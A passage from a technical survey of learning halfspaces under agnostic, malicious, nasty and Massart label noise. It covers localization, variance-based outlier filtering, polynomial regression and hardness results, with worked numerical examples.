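Logistic regression can do worse than the general bound suggests. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) constructed a well-behaved distribution on which the minimizer of the logistic loss has error of order √opt, or about 3% when opt is 0.1%. They also showed that one further convex fit, with the hinge loss, reduces the error to opt times a logarithmic factor on every well-behaved distribution. Earlier methods needed about log(1/opt) fits.

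Localization also uses a convex loss, but the lower bound does not apply because each round minimizes the loss on a different distribution. In the last band the noise rate is a constant, so the logarithm of its inverse is also a constant.

### Gradient descent on a bounded loss

Diakonikolas and colleagues eliminate the rounds by using a nonconvex loss, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(y(w·x)/σ)), where w is a unit vector. The loss is close to 0 for examples far on the correct side of the boundary and close to 1 for those far on the wrong side, so an example with a flipped label has a loss of at most 1, however far it is from the boundary. The loss is steep only within a few multiples of σ from the boundary, so σ acts as a soft version of the band's half-width.

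The learner runs stochastic gradient descent. It starts from any unit vector, takes a small step against the gradient at each new example, and rescales the vector to length 1. The loss is non-convex, so descent could get stuck at a bad vector. The proof rules this out when opt is at most a small constant times σ, by showing that the gradient is then bounded away from zero at every unit vector w that is more than a constant times σ from both the target and its opposite. The learner keeps all the vectors it passes through and uses fresh data to pick a good one.

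Choosing σ involves the same trade-off as choosing the last band. The clean examples contribute at least a constant to the gradient, and the flipped ones at most a constant times √(opt/σ). If σ is too small, the few examples that still matter may all have flipped labels, and if it is too large, the guarantee on the angle is weak. The best σ is a constant multiple of opt. Since opt is unknown, the learner searches over a grid of values.

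The proof needs only the density and tail bounds on two-dimensional projections, so it also covers some heavy-tailed inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the constants in the proof give a C of about two billion, so the bound is informative only if opt is below one in four billion. The sample size is of order d/ε⁴ up to logarithms, compared with Shen's d/ε. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants, the proof needs 10¹¹ examples and Shen's needs 10⁵.

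### From a constant factor to 1 + μ

Localization and polynomial regression can also work together. Daniely (2014), in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, combined them to reach (1+μ)opt + ε for homogeneous halfspaces and inputs uniform on the sphere:

1. Run localization to get a halfspace w whose error is at most a constant times opt.
2. Choose a strip around its boundary, wide enough that w and the best halfspace rarely disagree outside it.
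3. Run polynomial regression on the examples in the strip.
4. Label inputs with w outside the strip and with the polynomial inside it.

Suppose opt is 1%, the goal is an error of 1.5%, and w is at an angle of 0.1 radians to the best halfspace. A strip with a half-width of 0.3 standard deviations contains 24% of inputs, and using w outside it adds at most 0.035% to the error. Inside the strip, the polynomial's error may therefore exceed the best halfspace's by about 0.47% of all inputs, which is 2% of the inputs in the strip. If opt is instead 0.1% and the goal is 0.15%, the angle is ten times smaller and the strip ten times narrower, but the allowance inside the strip is still 2%. Regression on all inputs would have to cut its excess error from 0.5% to 0.05%, which requires a polynomial of about 100 times the degree.

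The degree therefore depends on μ but not on opt or ε. Daniely shows that a degree of order log³(1/μ)/μ² is enough, which gives a running time polynomial in 1/ε and in d raised to that degree. Inside the strip, the projection of x onto the best halfspace's weight vector no longer has its usual distribution, so the proof needs a new polynomial approximation to the sign function. The proof relies on the sphere's projections keeping their light tails after the restriction. With μ of order ε, the scheme reaches opt + ε in nearly the same time as plain regression, so varying μ covers the whole range between the two guarantees.

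The resulting classifier is not a halfspace, and Daniely left open a proper version and other input distributions. The 2026 work on multi-index models by Diakonikolas and colleagues extends the guarantee to every log-concave distribution and to any function of a fixed number of halfspaces with arbitrary thresholds. For fixed μ, the running time is polynomial in d but slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε, because it grows as 2 raised to a power of log(1/ε).

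### Thresholds far from the centre

The localization proof assumes that the target's boundary passes through the centre of the distribution. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the target labels x positive only when w·x > 3, which happens for 0.135% of inputs. Two such halfspaces disagree on at most 0.27% of inputs even if they face in opposite directions, so a small error no longer implies a small angle. The band also becomes much easier to corrupt, because a band of half-width 0.1 around this boundary contains only 0.09% of inputs. An adversary who corrupts 0.01% of all labels can corrupt 11% of the labels in this band, compared with 0.13% for a band through the centre. Labelling every input negative could still give an error of 14 times opt.

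In *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart found a way to move the boundary to the centre for Gaussian inputs. Their learner first estimates the Chow parameters, which are the means of y and of each product y·xᵢ, and finds a halfspace that roughly matches them. This halfspace has error of order η·√log(1/η). The learner then accepts each input with a probability given by a bell-shaped function of w·x. Multiplying a Gaussian density by such a function gives another Gaussian density, and the learner chooses the function so that the new Gaussian is centred on the current boundary and narrow across it.

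Stretching the narrow direction restores a standard Gaussian. The selection may have raised the noise rate, but the stretching magnifies the remaining error in the halfspace by nearly the same factor. Even a rough fit to the new data therefore improves the original classifier. The logarithmic factor is smaller because it now depends on the higher noise rate. Repeating the step with narrower Gaussians reduces the error to O(η), even under nasty noise. For other log-concave inputs, no such selection is available, and the paper guarantees only an error of order √η.

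Nobody improved on this square root in polynomial time for log-concave inputs until 2026, when the work on multi-index models achieved an error of opt times a logarithmic factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues use boosting, which trains weak classifiers on reweighted data. The reweighted inputs are no longer log-concave, so the learner cuts the space into convex regions until, in most of them, the low-degree moments of the reweighted inputs nearly match the original ones. In these regions it can find a classifier that beats guessing. Matching the first two moments takes polynomial time but leaves the logarithmic factor. Matching the first four removes that factor, but searching for a mismatch then takes more than polynomial time in 1/ε.

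Zheng's November 2026 algorithm is proper and achieves a constant factor in fully polynomial time. Suppose the target's positive side is the smaller one, and let p be its probability. If η is at least a constant fraction of p, always predicting negative is good enough, because its error is at most p + η, which is O(η). If p is not small, the learner estimates the mean input of each class. The segment between the two means crosses the target's boundary, so the learner runs the sigmoid method repeatedly, using closely spaced points on the segment as the origin.

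The hard case is a small p with a much smaller η. Most positively labelled inputs are then genuine, so the learner can use them to estimate the mean and covariance of the small side. From these estimates it finds a larger halfspace K that contains a good part of the small side but has probability only a constant times p. Both classes make up a fair share of K, so the method for balanced classes works there. The noise rate in K is at most of order η/p, and the halfspace learned there has error of at most the same order on K.

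In the example with threshold 3, suppose K has probability 1.35%, ten times that of the small side. The corrupted labels, which are 0.01% of the total, can then make up at most 0.74% of the labels in K. If the learner's error rate in K is five times that, 3.7%, its mistakes there make up 0.05% of all inputs.

Zheng proves that a halfspace that is accurate enough on K is also accurate on the other 98.65% of inputs. Once its disagreement with the target inside K is below a fixed constant, its disagreement over the whole space is at most a constant times p times the disagreement inside K. The factor p cancels the 1/p in the noise rate and leaves an error of order η. This step uses log-concavity directly, since it limits how fast the density can rise just beyond the target's boundary.

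| Affine halfspaces | Inputs | Error, up to constants | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017 | Gaussian | opt + ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| The same paper | log-concave | √opt + ε, up to logarithms | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026 | log-concave | opt + ε, up to logarithms | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| The same paper | log-concave | opt + ε | polynomial in d, more than polynomial in 1/ε |
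| Zheng, 2026 | log-concave | opt + ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |

For Gaussian inputs, a learner can also combine a constant-factor guarantee with differential privacy using relatively few extra examples. The proper learner in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* handles any threshold and needs about d/ε² + d/(ε·ε′) examples, where ε′ is the privacy parameter and smaller values mean stronger privacy. With d = 1,000, ε = 1% and ε′ = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs 10 million examples without privacy, and privacy adds 100,000.

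## When inputs as well as labels are corrupted: removing outliers

Under malicious noise the adversary also chooses inputs, and a few chosen inputs can greatly increase the error of a learner that tolerates flipped labels well. For example, the averaging rule uses the mean of y·x, which on clean data with standard Gaussian inputs in 10,000 dimensions has length about 0.8 and points along the target's weight vector w. Suppose the adversary replaces 0.1% of the examples with positively labeled examples at 100v, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to w. These move the mean by 0.1 in the direction of v. The resulting halfspace is 0.125 radians from the target and mislabels 4% of inputs, 40 times the noise rate. Flipping 0.1% of the labels instead causes at most 0.27% error.

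Testing points one at a time cannot catch the planted points. A Gaussian input in 10,000 dimensions nearly always has a length between 97 and 103, so a planted point of length 100 looks typical. The planted points are extreme along v, where genuine inputs rarely exceed 4, but every genuine input is equally extreme along its own direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in their work on nasty noise that a learner that discarded every point with an extreme value in some direction would discard everything. The learner must find the direction the adversary is using.

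Comparing pairs of points helps somewhat. Two genuine inputs have squared lengths of 10,000 and an inner product of around ±100, so they are nearly perpendicular and about 141 apart. Kalai and colleagues therefore proposed removing pairs that are too close together, which eliminates the planted points at 100v. The adversary can instead give each planted point a component of only 10 along v and choose the rest at random. The inner product of two planted points is then about 100 on average, which is within the normal range for genuine pairs. But these points move the mean by only 0.01, and the error falls to 0.4%. In d dimensions, the adversary can use a component of about d^(1/4) without being detected, compared with √d under plain averaging.

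### Checking the variance in every direction

The variance along v combines evidence from all the points. Genuine inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The points at 100v raise the variance along v to 11, and the better-hidden points raise it to 1.1. With 100 million examples, sampling error changes the variance in any direction by only about 2%, so even an increase to 1.1 is detectable.

The learner doesn't need to know v, because an eigenvalue computation finds the direction of largest variance. For Gaussian inputs, the filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues works as follows:

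1. *Prune.* Discard points much longer than any genuine input is likely to be.
2. *Search.* Compute the mean of xxᵀ over the sample and find the direction u with the largest variance.
3. *Stop if the variance is normal.* If the variance along u exceeds 1 by no more than a small allowance, average y·x over the remaining points and output the result.
4. *Remove.* Otherwise, find a threshold T such that far more points have |u·x| > T than the Gaussian tail allows. Discard those points and return to step 2.

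In the example, T = 5 works. About six in ten million Gaussian points fall beyond 5, but one in a thousand points in the sample does, so more than 99.9% of the discarded points are planted. Other versions of the method reduce the weights of suspicious points instead of discarding them.

Some planted points may survive outlier removal, but their effect is limited. If they make up a fraction η of the sample and contribute V to the variance along some direction, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that they shift the mean in that direction by at most √(ηV). The learner has to tolerate some variance from extreme points, or it would remove genuine points in the tail. The most extreme 0.1% of Gaussian inputs contribute about 0.013 to the variance. If the learner tolerates that much, surviving planted points that make up 0.1% of the sample move the mean by at most about 0.004, which adds about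 0.15% to the error. For Gaussian inputs in general, the effect is of order η·√log(1/η) in any number of dimensions.

A nasty adversary can also delete genuine examples. Deletions don't raise the variance, so the filter doesn't detect them. Light tails limit their effect, however: deleting the 0.1% of examples with the largest y(v·x) moves the mean by only 0.0034.

### Why the check needs the assumption

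The filter compares the sample with what the learner knows about genuine inputs. If genuine inputs could have any distribution, 0.1% of them might really lie at 100v, and a variance of 11 would be no reason to remove them. The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore requires a tail bound and approximate values of the genuine second moments. A learner who knows the variances only to within 10% has to tolerate a variance of 1.1, which lets the better-hidden points escape removal.

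Isotropy is a stronger assumption when inputs are corrupted than when only labels are. If the inputs are clean, a learner can estimate their covariance from the training data and change coordinates to make it the identity. Planted points can distort that estimate, so the learner needs either a clean unlabelled sample or a covariance estimator that resists corruption.

### Combining the check with localization

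Localization fails under malicious noise unless the learner removes outliers. The adversary can plant wrongly labelled points close to the target's boundary but extremely far from the origin. These points lie in the band, and their hinge loss can exceed the total for all the genuine examples.

Awasthi and colleagues add a step to each round to prevent this. Suppose the band has half-width b around the current vector u, and the candidates are the vectors of length at most 1 within distance r of u. Before fitting, the learner gives each input x in the band a weight q(x) between 0 and 1 such that

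- the average weight is at least 1 − ξ, for a small constant ξ;
- for every candidate a, the average of q(x)(a·x)² is at most a constant times b² + r².

It then samples examples in proportion to their weights and minimizes the hinge loss on them as before.

Suitable weights exist because of the assumption on the inputs. Giving every genuine point weight 1 and every planted point weight 0 satisfies both conditions, since the genuine inputs in the band have a small mean of (a·x)² for every candidate a. The learner can't compute these weights, but any weights that meet both conditions will work. A planted point may keep its full weight, as long as the planted points together do not inflate the mean of (a·x)².

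The second condition imposes one linear constraint on the weights for each of infinitely many candidates. To check a trial set of weights, the learner finds the candidate a with the largest weighted average of (a·x)². This search resembles an eigenvector computation and takes polynomial time. If that candidate violates its constraint, a convex-programming solver uses the violated constraint to improve the weights.

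Working inside the band makes the check much stricter, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound then allows a higher noise rate. If a single check on all the data only keeps the variance below a constant, the planted points can still have an effect of order √η, so an error of ε requires a noise rate of order ε². In a band of half-width b, the planted points, like flipped labels, change the rescaled hinge loss by at most a constant times √(η/b), which only has to stay below a fixed constant. The last band has b proportional to ε, so the algorithm tolerates a noise rate proportional to ε.

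### How the tolerable rate rose

The table gives the malicious noise rates at which polynomial-time algorithms for homogeneous halfspaces keep the error below ε. The last column omits constant factors and, in the first and third rows, logarithmic factors.

| Method | Inputs | Tolerable rate | ε = 10%, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | any | ε/d | 0.001% |
| Averaging | uniform on the sphere | ε/√d | 0.1% |
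| Averaging without close pairs | uniform on the sphere | ε/d^(1/4) | 1% |
| Variance check, 2009 | uniform on the sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) | 0.09% |
| Variance check, 2009 | log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) | 0.0008% |
| Localization with weights | log-concave | ε | 10% |

Klivans, Long and Servedio introduced the variance check for halfspaces in 2009. Their rates were the first to fall only logarithmically with d, but the extra factors of ε lower them considerably. At ε = 10%, ignoring constants, their rate for uniform inputs exceeds that of close-pair removal only above about 3.5 billion dimensions.

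The 10% in the last row can't be literally right, because no deterministic learner can guarantee 10% error at noise rates of 9.1% or more. The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues matches this limit only up to an unspecified constant.

Their original analysis needed a number of examples that grew like d³. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, reduced this to about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, using essentially the same algorithm. For d = 1,000, the factor that depends on d falls from a billion to a thousand. The sample must be large enough for its genuine points to pass the variance check for every candidate at once. Shen bounded the required size with an inequality for sums of random matrices, which is tighter here than the general-purpose bounds in earlier proofs.

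If the target uses only s of the d coordinates, the required number of examples can grow more slowly with d. The algorithm in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen and Zhang, 2021) still tolerates a noise rate proportional to ε and needs about s²·log⁵(d)/ε examples. With s = 10 and d = 1 million, however, s²·log⁵(d) is about 50 million, which is more than d, so the saving appears only in much higher dimensions.

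### What a variance check misses

If the genuine inputs can form clusters, an adversary can hide planted points among them. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) studies mixtures of log-concave distributions whose classes are separated by a margin. For such data, a learner can tolerate a constant malicious noise rate with one reweighting and one hinge-loss fit, without localization. The proven rate is 2^(−32), or about one example in four billion. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) uses the same approach for sparse targets.

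Li shows that the variance check limits this method. Suppose two small genuine clusters lie at distance σ/√η from the centre, on opposite sides, and the adversary adds a fraction η of planted points at the same places. The planted points add only η·σ²/η = σ² to the variance, which the check has to allow. No reweighting that ignores labels can separate them from the genuine points there, and their effect on the fit is of order √η, which is about 3.2% when η = 0.1%.

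Checking fourth moments as well exposes these points, because their fourth powers contribute σ⁴/η. Checking moments up to degree 2t reduces the effect to order η^(1−1/(2t)). For t = 2 and η = 0.1%, this is 0.56%, ignoring constants. The running time grows as n^(O(t)) for n examples, and the constants also grow with t. Li's lower bounds apply only to methods that rely on moment checks, so a different kind of algorithm might beat those bounds.

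### Algorithms for nasty noise

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues already handles nasty noise, and it can be applied to monomials as well as coordinates. For a target of degree k, the learner looks for a polynomial of degree at most k whose mean square on the sample is too large. To tell what is too large, the learner must know the moments of the uncorrupted input distribution up to degree 2k.

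On the cube, the same filter gives error 2^(−Ω((log 1/η)^(1/3))). This bound doesn't depend on d, but it is weak. For η = 0.1%, it is about 23%, ignoring the constant in the exponent. Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved the bound to a fixed power of η by adding outlier removal to their algorithm for the cube. Their proof uses a general result that a learner that tolerates an adversary who must commit to a corrupted distribution in advance can be converted into one that tolerates an adversary who sees the sample first.

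Shen showed that, for homogeneous halfspaces and log-concave inputs, localization with weights has error O(η) under a relaxed form of nasty noise. In this form, the learner requests a new sample in each of about log(1/ε) rounds and the adversary corrupts a fraction η of each sample, whereas in the usual definition the learner gets all its data at once. Shen left open whether an efficient algorithm could match both the noise tolerance and the sample size under the usual definition.

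### Filtering before polynomial regression

All these algorithms lose an unspecified constant factor. Polynomial regression avoids such a loss under label noise, but planted inputs affect it more than they affect averaging. A polynomial p* that approximates the target well on genuine inputs can be enormous at a planted one, so a single planted point can give p* an arbitrarily large absolute error on the sample. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by filtering the sample first.

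Their learner also needs a reference sample of unlabelled inputs from the true marginal, which the adversary cannot alter. The filter searches over polynomials of bounded degree whose mean absolute value on the reference sample is small. If one of these polynomials, g, has too large a sum over the training inputs, the filter finds a cut-off that |g| exceeds at least twice as often in the training sample as in the reference sample. It discards the training points where |g| exceeds the cut-off and searches again. Up to sampling error, at least half of the discarded points were planted by the adversary.

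Filtering protects the regression by limiting the average of the polynomial p*² − 1. On genuine inputs, p* is usually close to +1 or −1, so this average is close to zero. After filtering, the average over the remaining points is also close to zero or negative, so |p*| can be much larger than 1 on only a few of them. A typical surviving planted point therefore does about as much damage as a flipped label. The learner doesn't need to know p*, because the filter checks every polynomial of this kind.

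Counting mistakes then gives an error of 2η + ε. Each planted point that survives the filter can cause the classifier to make one mistake on the genuine data, and the filter can remove one genuine point for each planted point it removes. Together these two effects contribute at most η. The genuine examples that the adversary deleted contribute the other η.

The theorem requires a hypercontractive marginal, meaning that the high moments of any low-degree polynomial are bounded in terms of its mean absolute value. Gaussian distributions, log-concave distributions and product distributions on the cube all qualify. The reference sample must come from the actual marginal, whereas localization needs no reference sample and works for every isotropic log-concave distribution. The proof also needs a polynomial with squared error of order ε⁴. For a halfspace with Gaussian inputs, this requires degree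 of order 1/ε⁸, compared with 1/ε² under label noise.

In 2026, Klivans and colleagues reduced the exponent in the running time to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs or inputs uniform on the cube. Learning these halfspaces with nasty noise now takes hardly more time than with label noise. They also reduced the error to η + ε by allowing randomized classifiers.

The method builds on an idea of Blanc. For each candidate halfspace c, the learner estimates how much of the sample the adversary must have corrupted if c is the target. It then looks for a randomized classifier whose error against each c is at most that amount plus ε. For the true target, the amount is at most η, so the classifier's error is at most η + ε. For example, suppose two halfspaces disagree on 2% of inputs, and the data are equally consistent with either being the target and 1% of the sample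 being corrupted. A classifier that tosses a fair coin on the inputs where they disagree has error 1% against both.

This estimate requires knowing the marginal. Blanc proved that under nasty noise, no single learner can guarantee an error below 1.5η for every marginal, even with unlimited data and computing time. A trustworthy unlabelled sample therefore lowers the best achievable error from 1.5η to η.

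### When most of the data are planted

Iterative filtering can also handle samples in which the planted points outnumber the genuine ones. In the heavy contamination model of the 2025 paper, the adversary sees the genuine examples and can add arbitrary labelled points to make the sample up to Q times as large, but it can't delete anything. The error on the genuine distribution is guaranteed to be at most Q·opt_total + ε, where opt_total is the lowest error that any halfspace achieves on the whole contaminated sample.

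Suppose there are 10,000 genuine examples and 20,000 planted ones, so Q = 3. If some halfspace mislabels only 1% of the whole sample, or 300 points, the bound is 3% + ε, because all 300 mistakes could be on genuine examples. If the planted labels are random, even the best halfspace may mislabel about a third of the sample, and the bound is about 100%. The theorem is useful only when one halfspace fits nearly all the data, including the planted points.

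An exhaustive search for such a halfspace would give the same bound. The difficulty is computational, because the planted inputs can turn a Gaussian sample into a hard worst-case one. The filter removes enough planted inputs for polynomial regression to work again. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs or inputs uniform on the cube, the running time is d^(Q²/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At Q = 2 and ε = 10%, the exponent is about 40,000 even without those factors, so the result is purely theoretical.

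Heavy contamination also requires a stronger form of approximation. The target must lie between two low-degree polynomials at every point, and the means of the two polynomials must differ by at most order ε²/Q. Halfspaces have such polynomials. Monotone functions on the cube, whose output never falls when a coordinate rises, have ordinary low-degree approximations but can't be learned efficiently under heavy contamination. Klivans and colleagues prove this with two targets, one labelling every point + and the other labelling every point −. The adversary adds an equal number of random points with the opposite label. Given two random points of the cube, one is almost never at least as large as the other in every coordinate, so some monotone function fits the entire sample and opt_total is zero. But a learner can't tell which label is genuine until the sample size is exponential in d.

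### Is nasty noise harder than malicious noise?

Whether a guarantee for malicious noise carries over to nasty noise depends on the input distribution and the algorithm. For learners that work for every input distribution, the conversion by Blanc and colleagues turns a learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η into one with error 1.01(ε(1−η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. For example, an error of 5% at η = 2% becomes about 7%. Blanc later showed that this increase is essentially unavoidable.

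This has limited use for halfspaces, because efficient algorithms for arbitrary marginals tolerate so little noise. It does carry over Kearns and Li's method, which turns any noise-free learner that needs m examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m.

With a fixed marginal, the conversion can fail. The counterexamples use uniform inputs on the cube and assume that one-way functions exist. For any constant r, however large, there is a class that an efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy at some constant rate η of malicious noise, but that no efficient algorithm learns to even 51% accuracy at nasty noise rate η/r. The learner for malicious noise uses contradictions in the data. If an input appears with both labels, the adversary must have planted at least one of the two examples, which reveals something about its strategy.

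For algorithms that ignore contradictions, moving from malicious to nasty noise reduces the tolerable noise rate by at most about a factor of two. Blanc and colleagues say an algorithm ignores contradictions if its output stays the same when someone adds both (x, +) and (x, −) to the sample. If such an algorithm tolerates 2% malicious noise for a fixed input distribution, an efficient learner exists for any nasty noise rate below 1%, with nearly the same error. The factor of two is the best possible if one-way functions exist.

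The averaging rule meets this definition because the two contributions cancel. An algorithm that removes outliers generally doesn't, because a contradictory pair far from the origin raises the sample variance and can change which points the algorithm removes. The conversion therefore doesn't apply to localization with weights, so Shen analysed nasty noise separately. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved an O(η) guarantee directly, which shows that the noise rates efficient algorithms tolerate in the two models differ by at most a constant factor.

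## When label noise is bounded at every point

The algorithms for Gaussian and log-concave inputs tolerate an adversary that chooses which labels to flip, and rely on the input distribution to limit the damage. Massart noise instead restricts the adversary by capping the flip probability η(x) at η < 1/2 for every input. In an equivalent definition that Sloan gave in 1988, the adversary controls each label independently with probability η, so it cannot give up flips on some inputs to make more where they would do the most damage. The model suits human annotation, where some inputs are harder to label than others.

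Suppose one input in 15 is ambiguous and gets the wrong label 30% of the time, while all other labels are correct. Then η = 30% and opt = 2%. If the inputs are arbitrary, efficient algorithms can guarantee an error of about 30%, and there is strong evidence that they cannot do better. If the inputs are well-behaved, efficient algorithms can get as close to 2% as the user likes.

For three decades, nobody knew whether any useful guarantee was possible for arbitrary inputs. Even for disjunctions with η = 1%, there was no known efficient algorithm with 49% error. In *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) gave an efficient algorithm that reaches error η + ε for every halfspace.

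### An algorithm for arbitrary inputs

Suppose first that every input has length at most 1 and lies at least γ, the margin, from the target's boundary. The algorithm uses a "leaky" loss, which charges (1−λ)|w·x| for a misclassified example and pays back λ|w·x| for a correctly classified one. If err(w, x) is the probability that w mislabels x, the expected loss at x is

(err(w, x) − λ)·|w·x|.

The learner sets λ slightly above η. The target mislabels x with probability η(x), which is below λ, so every input contributes a negative amount to the target's loss. Because the loss is convex, gradient descent finds some w with negative average loss.

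If the loss is negative, there is a threshold T such that the error of w among inputs with |w·x| ≥ T is below λ. If no such T existed, averaging over all thresholds would give a loss of at least zero. The error over all inputs can still be large. For example, let λ = 0.3, and suppose that half of the inputs have |w·x| = 0.8 and an error of 10%, while the other half have |w·x| = 0.2 and an error of 60%. The average loss is −0.08 + 0.03 = −0.05, although w mislabels 35% of all examples.

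The algorithm labels the inputs region by region:

1. *Fit.* Minimize the leaky loss on the inputs that have no rule yet.
2. *Cut.* Find the T with the lowest error among inputs with |w·x| ≥ T, considering only regions that contain at least a γε share of the remaining inputs.
3. *Remove.* Use w for that region, set its inputs aside, and return to step 1 until less than an ε share of all inputs remains.

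The output is a list of halfspaces with thresholds, and the first one whose region contains x determines the label, so the learner is improper. When there is no margin, the algorithm removes outliers and rescales the data in each round, which leaves enough inputs far from every hyperplane through the origin. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the number of bits in an example.

Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their proof for data with a margin uses the noise bound only once, to show that the target's loss is negative. Under agnostic noise, that loss can be positive. Suppose 2% of the inputs lie at distance 1 from the target's boundary and the rest at distance 0.01. An adversary who flips every label in the far group adds 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 to the target's loss, while the other inputs subtract only 0.003. A Massart adversary with η = 30% can raise the far group's contribution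 to at most zero. The noise bound thus limits the effect of distant inputs, as light tails do for Gaussian data.

### Why the error stops at η

The learner does not know which inputs are noisy, so it can't safely choose λ below η. With λ = 10% in the example, each ambiguous input would add 0.2|w·x| to the target's loss. If the ambiguous inputs were much farther from the boundary than the others, the total would be positive. With λ just above 30%, the proof guarantees only that the error in each region is at most about 30%, even where every label is correct.

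A small opt helps slightly, because it makes the loss in the first round more negative. The proof then lowers the error bound by about γ²(η − opt)²/16. With γ = 0.1, the bound falls from 30% to 29.995%.

Changing the loss does not help much. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, for any decreasing convex loss, thresholding its minimizer can leave an error proportional to η in every region. Minimizing a single convex loss over all the data is worse. For each such loss, they construct a distribution with margin γ on which the minimizer's error is at least η/(8γ) or 1/2, whichever is smaller. At η = 30%, the error is therefore at least 50% when the margin is 0.075 or less.

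### Fewer examples when there is a margin

The 2019 algorithm needs a very large sample. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, both from January 2025, give algorithms that need a much smaller sample and also return a halfspace. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Examples | γ = 0.1, ε = 1% |
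|---|---|---|
| List of halfspaces, 2019 | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10¹³ |
| Earlier proper learner, 2020 | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10¹⁰ |
| Both 2025 learners | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10⁶ |
| Unlimited computing time, error opt + ε | 1/(γ²ε) | 10⁴ |

The older methods estimate a loss inside a region that may hold only an ε share of the inputs, so they discard most of their examples. The new ones keep every example and give more weight to those near the current boundary. In *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, each example changes w by a multiple of x/(|w·x| + γ). With η = 30%, a correctly classified example moves the boundary away from its input with strength 0.6, and a misclassified one moves it towards its input with strength 1.4. If w agrees with the target at an input with 30% noise, the two effects cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. At cleaner inputs, the average update moves the boundary away from the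 input if w agrees with the target there, and towards it otherwise.

This matches the best known sample size for random flips at a fixed rate. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite evidence that efficient algorithms need about 1/ε² examples even for random flips. The error guarantee is still η + ε.

### Evidence that η is a real barrier

All these algorithms can run on approximate averages alone, which makes them statistical query (SQ) algorithms. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) proved that efficient SQ algorithms cannot get error below some constant multiple of η, even when opt is tiny. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raised the bound to η. An SQ algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries, or queries of more than polynomial accuracy, to get error below η. This holds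 even if opt is as small as 2^(−(log d)^c) for a constant c below 1 and every flip probability is either 0 or η.

In rough outline, their construction, adapted to η = 30% and opt = 2%, uses inputs that are Gaussian except along a hidden direction v. Labels are + with probability 70% and − with probability 30%. When the label is +, v·x lies in one of many thin, evenly spaced strips. The strips for negative labels are shifted within 1.83 standard deviations of the centre so that they don't overlap the positive ones. Farther out, the two sets of strips coincide.

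In the central region, which holds 93.3% of the inputs, an input's position determines its label. In the outer 6.7%, each label is − with probability 30%. A polynomial in v·x can be negative on the central negative strips and positive on all other strips, so it errs only on the outer negative examples, which are 2% of all examples. The monomial lift turns this polynomial into a halfspace. However, both sets of strips nearly match the Gaussian's low-degree moments, so an efficient SQ algorithm cannot distinguish the labels from ones independent of the inputs, and it can do no better than always answering +, which has an error of 30%.

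The 2020 construction lost a constant factor because, where its strips overlap, positive examples could be less dense than negative ones. If they were half as dense, the overall share of negative labels would have to fall from 30% to 17.6% to keep the noise there within the Massart bound, and the lower bound on the error would fall too.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, extended the hardness result to all polynomial-time algorithms, including improper learners. They assume that learning with errors (LWE), with n secret numbers, a modulus polynomial in n and errors of order √n, cannot be solved in time 2^(n^β) for any β below 1. Under this assumption, when η = 1/3 and opt = 2^(−(log d)^(1−ζ)) for any constant ζ between 0 and 1, no learner can get its error below a certain constant multiple of η in time d^((log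 d)^χ), where χ is a small positive number that depends on ζ. This rules out every guarantee of the form C·opt + ε for arbitrary inputs.

The proof builds similar strips out of LWE samples. The errors in those samples blur the edges of the strips, and where blurred edges meet, both labels can be equally likely, which is not allowed under Massart noise. The reduction therefore cuts gaps in the negative strips to keep the edges apart. The theorem does not specify the constant in front of η, so it does not settle whether 10% error is achievable when η = 30% and opt = 2%. For SQ algorithms, Nasser and Tiegel's theorem rules out even 29% error.

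### What well-behaved inputs restore

The barrier at η no longer applies to homogeneous halfspaces if the inputs satisfy the density and tail bounds on two-dimensional projections. In their 2020 work on structured distributions, Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). It finds a halfspace that disagrees with the target on at most an ε share of inputs, so its error is at most opt + ε. For log-concave inputs, the best previous algorithm took time doubly exponential in a power of 1/(1 − 2η).

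The method is gradient descent on the sigmoid loss, which also gives the constant-factor guarantee for agnostic noise. The proof is easiest to see with a simplified loss whose gradient uses only the examples in a band around the current boundary. Let θ be the angle between w and the target, and consider the plane that contains both vectors:

1. Most inputs in a narrow band are far enough from the origin that the target's boundary does not separate them from the rest of the band on their side. Their correct labels all turn w towards the target.
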